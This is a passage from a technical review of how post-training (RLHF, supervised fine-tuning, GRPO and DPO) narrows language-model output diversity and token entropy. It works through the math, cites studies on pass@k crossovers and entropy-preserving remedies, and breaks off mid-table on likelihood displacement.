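A short calculation shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. If $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is the reward, the best possible model gives it a probability proportional to

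$$p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose three answers are equally good, and the base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their rewards are equal, fine-tuning doesn't change these probabilities. But if the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha\ln p(y)$ for familiar text, the new probability is proportional to $p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Even a small bonus has a large effect when the penalty $\beta$ is small enough. With $\alpha/\beta=4$, the three answers end up at 92%, 7% and 1%.

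The calculation assumes that raters would find the answers equally good if they were equally familiar. But familiar wording may also be clearer, so part of what looks like bias could be a reasonable judgement of quality.

### Which stage removes the variety?

Rater bias can't be the whole explanation, because much of the variety can disappear before any preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from Olmo 3, an open model family, all with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt.

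The checkpoints belong to three lines. Think models were trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two teacher models. Instruct models were built from the fine-tuned Think model by training it on 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. RL-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

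| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and a second round of supervised fine-tuning raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another. Preference training then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left.

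Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines where variety disappears. Their experiment supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct stage also had a different starting point and dropped the written reasoning. Both lines ended with about a third of the original variety, so the broader data didn't change the outcome much. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the original variety, but its models solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Other work finds that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can severely reduce the variety of answers.

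The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the final answers more alike. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on harder geometry problems, but the answers became hardly any more varied.

### Lost variety or lost errors?

Less variety can mean fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model gives the same correct answer 60% of the time and a different wrong answer each remaining time. Any two of its answers have a 64% chance of differing. If training removes all the errors, that chance drops to zero, but the model has lost nothing useful.

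Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice, once among all answers and once among correct answers only. If the decline persists among the correct ones, the model has lost valid alternatives as well as mistakes. The share that persisted depended on the task:

- 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format
- 57% to 64% for mathematics
- 38% for the programming problems in MBPP
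- less than 10% for those in HumanEval

This comparison works best when both models are measured on the same problems. The problems on which a weak base model produces two or more correct answers are mostly easy, and easy problems may allow fewer different solutions than hard ones.

The result can also depend on whether a study measures variety per correct answer or per attempt. Alexander Shypula and colleagues reported in 2025 that preference-tuned models had more variety among high-quality outputs than the models they started from. For example, if only 10 of a base model's 100 stories are readable, it produces at most 10 good ideas. A tuned model that writes 95 readable stories with 30 different ideas among them produces more, even though its stories are more alike on average.

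Developers often want a model's answers to become more alike. Someone who asks for the capital of France doesn't need several answers. In story writing, Think and Instruct both lost 63% of the base model's variety, measured as the effective number of different outputs, but a model acting as judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Losing variety matters more for questions on which people legitimately disagree. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. Embeddings can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones.

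Narrowing also reduces the benefit of drawing several samples. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but fewer within 16 attempts (95.7% vs. 98.2%). On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, a majority vote made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Similar answers from different models

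When fine-tuning narrows each model's answers, asking several models adds less variety than one might expect. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was still 0.71 to 0.82.

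Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or text from other models as possible causes. But they compared finished models, so their results don't show how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning.

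*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang compared the scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In Jiang's data, the figure for all pairs was 61%, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models did converge, but by less than the original comparison implied.

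Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of metaphors about time, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers were therefore even more concentrated on one idea than the two groups suggest, though there were many rare alternatives. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers to the same request, nobody can say how much of this concentration is a fault. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

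### What prompting can recover

A fine-tuned model may give its least varied answers only when the prompt includes the chat template's markers for each speaker's turn. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five fine-tuned models the same instructions with and without these markers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing them doubled the average distance between continuations of a short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. The weights were the same in both cases, so training had not erased the more varied behaviour. This is compatible with the Olmo result, which came from leaving out the reasoning rather than the chat markers.

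Removing the template can make answers worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template, and it solved 39% of GSM8K problems when they kept the template and 24% when they removed it. A version they trained without any template solved 44%. This second model's answers to factual questions were as varied as the first model's were without the template, but its short-story continuations were nearly as uniform as the first model's were with the template. The template's markers seem to work partly as a cue for behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and a model can learn the same behaviour without them.

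Rewording the request also makes answers more varied, though perhaps less than embeddings suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then repeated the request with additions such as an instruction to avoid the most obvious choice. The embeddings of the answers spread out considerably. Among answers that a labelling model could assign to one idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify about doubled.

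Another approach is to ask for many answers at once, so that the model can take its earlier ones into account. Zhang and colleagues recommend also asking for the probability of each answer, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from this. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, its answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities if the prompt only asked for all the answers, and 87.2% if it also asked for probabilities. With a different prompt layout, the figures were 76.3% and 77.6%.

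A developer who needs thousands of examples has to make many requests. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had a small GPT-5 model write exam questions in 200 separate batches of five. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions nearly duplicated ones from the first 50. The model had not changed in between, but it had no record of what it had already written. Lingo and Chhajer then added recent ideas and neglected categories to each new prompt, and rejected any candidate too similar to an earlier one. The filter guarantees that no near-duplicates remain, but the accepted ideas also covered a reliably wider range of topics.

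## Why does reinforcement learning reduce entropy, and what does that cost?

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs because its data usually contain only one answer to each prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such data, and every answer that passes the check earns the same reward. Yet training still tends to make the model's token choices much more predictable, often within a few hundred updates. This change can't be detected from the loss curve, because the loss in reinforcement learning doesn't measure performance.

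### A loss that doesn't track performance

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem, often eight, by random sampling.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
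3. The training code turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one.
5. After one or more updates, the model writes new answers and the cycle starts again.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If six are right, each right answer has 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

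Let $A_i$ be the advantage of answer $i$, and let $r_{i,t}$ be the current probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability when the model wrote it. With $L$ tokens in total, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\sum_t \min\bigl(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

The clip function holds the ratio between two limits, usually 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token's probability moves past the limit in the rewarded direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

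At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the loss is the negative of the average advantage. If the answers are equally long, that average is zero whether the model got two answers right or six. The loss therefore doesn't measure accuracy at this step, although its gradient is not zero and the model still learns.

The loss can also change because the answers change length. Suppose two right answers have 100 tokens each and six wrong ones have 200 each. The loss is then 0.25. If the wrong answers shrink to 100 tokens each, the loss falls to zero, although the model still gets six of eight answers wrong.

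Simpler policy-gradient losses have the same problem. One version multiplies the negative log probability of each sampled answer by that answer's reward. If a problem has a single right answer with probability $q$, the expected loss is $-q\ln q$, which is about 0.095 whether the model is right 90% of the time or 2.6% of the time.

Developers track the average reward and the scores on held-out problems. Neither measures how varied the model's answers are, so developers also record the entropy of its token choices, averaged over those answers. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in this average.

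In 2023 Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues used "attention entropy collapse" for a different phenomenon, a fall in the entropy of the attention weights that determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier position. This fall accompanies unstable training, in which the loss swings or diverges, while entropy collapse in reinforcement learning can happen in a run that looks stable.

### Why entropy falls

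Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall with a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Take one position in a text, where the model gives token $v$ a score $z_v$ and a probability $\pi_v$. A small change $\Delta z_v$ in the scores changes each probability by about $\pi_v$ times the difference between $\Delta z_v$ and the average change. Putting this into the formula for entropy, $H$, gives

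$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\bigl(\ln \pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\bigr)$$

Entropy falls if the scores of already probable tokens rise more than those of improbable ones. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each score separately, a policy-gradient update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi_v A_v$$

The factor $\pi_v$ appears because the model samples probable tokens more often. Together, the two formulas imply that entropy falls when probable tokens also tend to have high advantages.

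Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and only one leads to the right answer. The table shows one update with $\eta=1$.

| | Before | Common token is right | Rare token is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common token | 80% | 84.6% | 74.4% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.569 |

If the rare token is right, entropy rises at first, peaks at 0.693 nats when the two tokens are equally likely, and then falls towards zero as training continues. But a base model's probable choices are right more often than its improbable ones, so training more often reinforces the likely token, which lowers entropy from the start.

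The update can even raise the score of one right answer more than that of another that is just as good. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong one has 20%. With $\eta=1$, the score of the first rises by 0.10 and that of the second by only 0.06, because the model samples the first more often. The natural policy gradient would raise both scores equally, but it takes too much computation for most language models.

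Cui and colleagues checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger for easy problems, where the model's probable answers are usually right.

For a single sampled token, the direction also depends on whether the answer was right. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive an approximate change in entropy proportional to

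$$-A\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\ln\pi + H)$$

where $\pi$ is the token's probability and $H$ the entropy at that position. The sign changes where $\pi = e^{-H}$, which is 61% at an entropy of 0.5 nats.

| | Token's probability above $e^{-H}$ | Token's probability below $e^{-H}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Most sampled tokens are above the threshold, so rewarding right answers mainly lowers entropy and penalising wrong ones mainly raises it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose entropy was about 0.37 before training. Training only on right answers reduced it to 0.015, close to the 0.018 reached with ordinary GRPO, while training only on wrong answers raised it to 0.88.

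### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. For each model and type of task, they fitted accuracy on held-out problems, $R$, to entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1, so the formula implies a maximum accuracy of $b-a$. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, for example, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero.

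Cui and colleagues used the formula to forecast results for the Qwen2.5 models over 200 training steps from the first 36, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms that compute advantages differently produced the same curve.

A close fit doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both changed quickly and then levelled off in these runs, so a smooth curve would connect them even if neither caused the other. Jin and colleagues separated them by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. After an early dip, entropy returned to around that value, while accuracy on a contest test kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. The ceiling therefore describes training without such an intervention. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that entropy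 has behaved differently in other training setups.

### What later tests measured

Two later studies tested different claims about entropy, though their results seem to conflict. In November 2025, Jin and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between entropy and benchmark scores. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026), Yu, Li and Wu correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases.

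Jin's group compared the *level* of entropy during training with scores on seven benchmarks. For pass@1, the rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks. They were stronger outside mathematics, at −0.89 for programming and 0.63 for following instructions. For pass@64, the correlations were positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59, so higher entropy was associated with solving more problems within 64 attempts, though not reliably.

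Yu and colleagues estimated the *change* in entropy between neighbouring checkpoints by measuring how the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary had changed and putting those changes into the covariance formula. The median error in the size of the entropy change was 12.7%. This is strong evidence for the formula linking scores to entropy, but the estimate isn't a forecast, because it uses score changes that have already happened. It also doesn't test whether the advantages produced those changes.

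Yu's results agree with Jin's on the level of entropy. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six methods, and the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early on, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, about as many as with GRPO (71.8%).

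Hao and colleagues challenge Cui's work more directly by testing the shortcut that Cui's group uses in practice. For each sampled token, the shortcut measures how far the log probability and the advantage lie above their batch averages, then multiplies the two. In three models, this estimate had almost no correlation (0.05 or less) with the actual change in entropy at each token. The shortcut compares tokens from unrelated contexts, and a probability of 60% can be high in one context and low in another. Hao's formula, which includes the entropy at each position, had correlations of about 0.4. The covariance across the vocabulary at one position therefore describes changes in entropy well, but the batch shortcut does not.

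### What a fall in entropy removes

As with the variety of answers after fine-tuning, a fall in entropy can simply reflect fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of a whole answer into three parts. If a model is right with probability $p$, then

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{right or wrong}) + p\,H(\text{right answers}) + (1-p)\,H(\text{wrong answers})$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, with two equally likely correct solutions and eight equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 2.08 nats. If training removes every mistake and keeps both solutions equally likely, entropy falls by two thirds, to 0.69 nats, without losing a correct solution. The model would lose one only if entropy then fell to zero.

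In Yu's experiments, wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones in all 12 comparisons. When both kinds of answer came from the same problems, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. Much of the early fall in entropy could therefore come from eliminating errors. But in every trained model whose results could be reported, the effective number of distinct solution strategies also fell, to between 84% and just under 100% of the base model's. Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, though this evidence comes from only five or six training methods per model size, each run once.

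Low entropy also makes a model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. The change was larger when they deliberately lowered entropy.

### Keeping entropy up

The remedies work by changing which tokens most influence the update. Jin's group tried many of these remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

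| Training | Final entropy | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Reweighted right answers, guided by entropy | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
| Bonus that holds entropy near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
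| Random removal of tokens from right answers | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Larger advantages for high-entropy tokens | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |

Most of the remedies raised pass@64 by two to four points and barely changed pass@1. These differences are small for tests of this size, because two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, and solving one more problem in either raises the average pass@64 by 0.7 points.

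**Asymmetric clipping** raises the upper limit on the ratio, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens, since a token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%. If a token starts at 0.1% and reaches the limit in each of 20 batches, it ends at 3.8% with a limit of 1.2 and 13.9% with a limit of 1.28. Raising the limit increases entropy because the probability of rare tokens in right answers can rise faster. Reducing the lower limit decreases entropy because training can suppress rare tokens in wrong answers further.

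**Covariance-based limits** act on very few tokens. Cui and colleagues found that their covariance estimate averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method ignores 0.02% of tokens, chosen at random from those with very high values. Their KL-Cov method instead penalises changes in the probabilities of the top 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens. In the researchers' own tests, average accuracy for a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 45.8% with GRPO to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was only about two points.

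Other groups saw less benefit. Hao's group measured 44.2% for GRPO, 45.7% for Clip-Cov and 44.4% for KL-Cov with a 7-billion-parameter model. In Jin's comparison, ignoring randomly chosen tokens from correct answers gave almost the same pass@1 as Clip-Cov but a lower pass@64. The batch estimate also predicts entropy changes poorly, so part of the benefit may come from weakening the updates on correct answers, regardless of which tokens the method selects.

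**Reweighting** controls entropy directly. Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on tokens from right answers by a weight between 0 and 1, which they lower when entropy is below a target and raise when it is above. This held entropy near the target of 0.2 and gave the highest pass@1 in their comparison, but it did slightly worse than GRPO on two tests outside mathematics. Hao's method, STEER, uses a formula to give less weight to tokens likely to change entropy a lot in either direction. It averaged 48.6% on six mathematics tests, 4.4 points above GRPO, though the group that designed the method reported this result.

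One plausible remedy is to add a term to the advantage that favours high-entropy tokens, as *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) does. The paper reports that entropy tends to be high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however". Hao and colleagues found that the added term can speed up the entropy collapse. High-entropy tokens change entropy the most, so giving them more influence accelerates any rise or fall already under way. In Jin's comparison, the method ended with slightly lower entropy than GRPO, but its pass@1 was among the best.

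**Anchoring** penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, using the same KL penalty as RLHF, with strength $\beta$. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) extends the formula for RLHF's optimal model to verifiable rewards. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal model's odds of a right answer are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the base model's. With $\beta=0.2$, a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time would be solved 60% of the time. The probability of each right answer to that problem would grow by the same factor, so their relative frequencies would not change, and no problem would become harder for the model.

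Actual training falls short of this ideal because it uses only a few samples per problem and every update also affects other problems. Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy, which is one reason many developers leave the penalty out.

Entropy also fell further when Jin's group reused each batch of answers for more updates. Final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%, while pass@1 rose by less than a point. Less varied training problems lowered entropy too.

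### Runaway entropy

Raising entropy too far makes the model's choices nearly random. Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the loss with different weights. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not beat the other methods they tried. The bonus encourages unpredictability at every position, including those where only one token makes sense, even when the rewards give no useful signal.

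A higher clipping limit can also let entropy drift upwards, because nothing holds it at a target value. More updates per batch speed up this rise, just as they speed up the fall under ordinary clipping. In Cui's runs, the higher limit helped early in training, but accuracy later levelled off and declined.

Entropy-preserving methods can also fail in other ways. In Yu's run with Clip-Cov on the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the failure, rewards did not differ within a group in most updates, so the model had little to learn from, and it did not recover. Tracking answer length and the share of finished answers would have revealed the failure at once.

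### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

The main concern about low entropy is that a model may stop finding solutions it could find before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$.

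Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that the base models gave reasonably high probability to the solutions of the models trained with reinforcement learning. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could solve problems that their base models could not.

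One reply is that pass@k gives credit for right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of solving a problem in 1,024 attempts. Base models produce more varied answers, which gives them more chances to be right by luck. Wen and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, and argue that reinforcement learning does improve models by that measure.

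Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest problems that each model solved in the school-level test GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of these successes, but a few dozen problems are too few to show how much guessing contributes to a gap of a few points. Programming problems are better evidence because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests, and Yue and colleagues report the same pattern there.

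### Which crossovers are real?

A chart of two crossing pass@k curves can also mislead for statistical reasons. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that the values for neighbouring $k$ come from the same answers, so their errors tend to occur together. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if the trained model is reliably ahead at one $k$ and reliably behind at a larger one, judged by a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once.

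Yang applied this standard to nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met it, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing several models. Yue's group had studied four of the nine. The curves for all four appeared to cross, between 25 and 74 attempts, but three of those crossings had no statistical support.

The length limit can change the result, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems.

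| Token limit | Unfinished, base model (%) | Unfinished, trained model (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6 | 12.2 | No crossover |
| 16,000 | 15.5 | 1.9 | Visible but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6 | 0.4 | Supported |

Here a tight token limit hid the crossover by cutting off the base model more often. A tight limit can also make trained models look worse than they are. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and another trained model, ProRL-1.5B, scored below the base model at every $k$ tested. With 8,000 tokens, the results did not support a loss for either model.

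To reduce these issues, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer. The table gives the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
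| AceReason-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Reinforcement learning can, but doesn't always, reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts at each. Most published crossovers lack support, but those models may still have lost some ability. For ProRL with the 16,000-token limit, Yang estimates that a test on 1,000 problems with 256 answers each would detect a loss of the observed size only 21% of the time. Adding problems improves the chance of detection much more than adding answers per problem.

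Yang also trained models from one base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. Four GRPO models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, though only one of these crossovers met the full standard. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, a gap that could be due to chance. Another model was fine-tuned on solutions it had not written itself, unlike the GRPO models. It stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts, although supervised fine-tuning has lowered pass@k in other experiments.

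### Problems stuck on one wrong answer

Yang found that reinforcement learning made most hard problems easier and a few almost impossible, which suggests that a crossover doesn't come from hard problems becoming harder in general. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL had 105 successful attempts on one problem and none on the other.

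A split like this can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. If a model solves a problem with a probability of 0.01 per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1-(1-0.01)^{256} \approx 0.92$$

Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of answering each of two problems correctly in one sample, and training raises one probability to 0.5 and lowers the other to 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51% because pass@256 on the second problem drops to 2.5%.

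On 33 of the 1,060 competition problems (3.1%), the base model succeeded at least once in 128 attempts and DeepScaleR never did. The count was also 33 for ProRL. In Yang's other comparisons with a crossover, the share was around 2%. Removing these problems from the test eliminated every crossover. At $k=128$ this was guaranteed, because the removed problems are by definition all those that only the base model solved. DeepScaleR's 2.0-point deficit comes from losing its 33 problems and gaining about 12 others.

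On the lost problems, more than 99% of the trained models' answers ended normally with a final result, so the length limit does not explain the losses. A single wrong result accounted for 51% to 58% of the answers, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. In about half the cases, that result was also the base model's most common mistake. This fits the covariance account, in which training strengthens whatever is already probable. It also resembles what happens when a model's own majority vote supplies the reward.

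ProRL may have missed some of the lost problems only by chance. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing it 128 times in a row. Yang therefore took the 22 lost problems from ProRL's test with the 16,000-token limit and collected 4,352 answers from ProRL to each. ProRL solved nine of them at least once but never solved the other 13.

Giving ProRL the beginning of a correct solution rarely helped. Yang tested this on nine of the persistent problems, using solutions by the base model. ProRL failed in all 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens and succeeded in 17% of attempts when given the first 4,096. In one case, it wrote the step needed for the right answer, then expressed doubt and returned to its usual wrong answer.

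More GRPO training is unlikely to fix such a problem, because GRPO can only reinforce a right answer that appears among the samples. At a success rate of 0.01, 7.7% of groups of eight answers contain at least one right answer. At 0.0001, fewer than one group in a thousand does.

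## How can a preference or reward objective improve while the answers get worse?

When a program can check every answer, a higher average reward at least means more right answers. Most requests have no such check, so developers train on judgements of which answer is better. A preference loss can then fall while the better answers become less likely, and a learned reward can rise because the model produces answers whose reward is too high.

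### A loss that measures only a difference

RLHF needs a separate reward model. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set out the derivation:

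1. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, people choose answer $y^+$ over answer $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.
2. Under RLHF's KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model's probability $\pi(y)$ is, as before, proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with $\pi_0$ for the base model. The reward therefore equals $\beta\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt.
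3. Putting this reward into the first formula cancels the constant, because only the difference between two rewards matters.

The loss for one pair is then

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and training changes the log probabilities of the two answers as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the preferred answer | −50 | −60 |
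| Log probability of the rejected answer | −52 | −92 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The preferred answer has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely. The loss has still dropped by more than 90%, because the rejected answer's log probability fell 30 nats further than the preferred answer's. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log probability had risen to −40 and the rejected answer's had fallen to −72. A log probability can't exceed zero, so the preferred answer's can rise by at most 50 nats, but the rejected answer's can fall without limit.

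*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of the preferred answers falls while the preference loss improves. Any one long answer starts out very improbable, so lowering its probability frees almost none for other answers. The fall matters because an update that makes one answer less likely usually does the same to similar answers, and together these may hold most of the probability.

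### Training on one prompt and one word

Earlier work attributed displacement to models being too small, to training with many examples or long answers, or to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees, with single-token answers. After brief supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt.

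The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. The last column lists tokens with a different meaning whose probability rose notably.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Other meanings that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% to 27% | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
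| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% to 77% | – |
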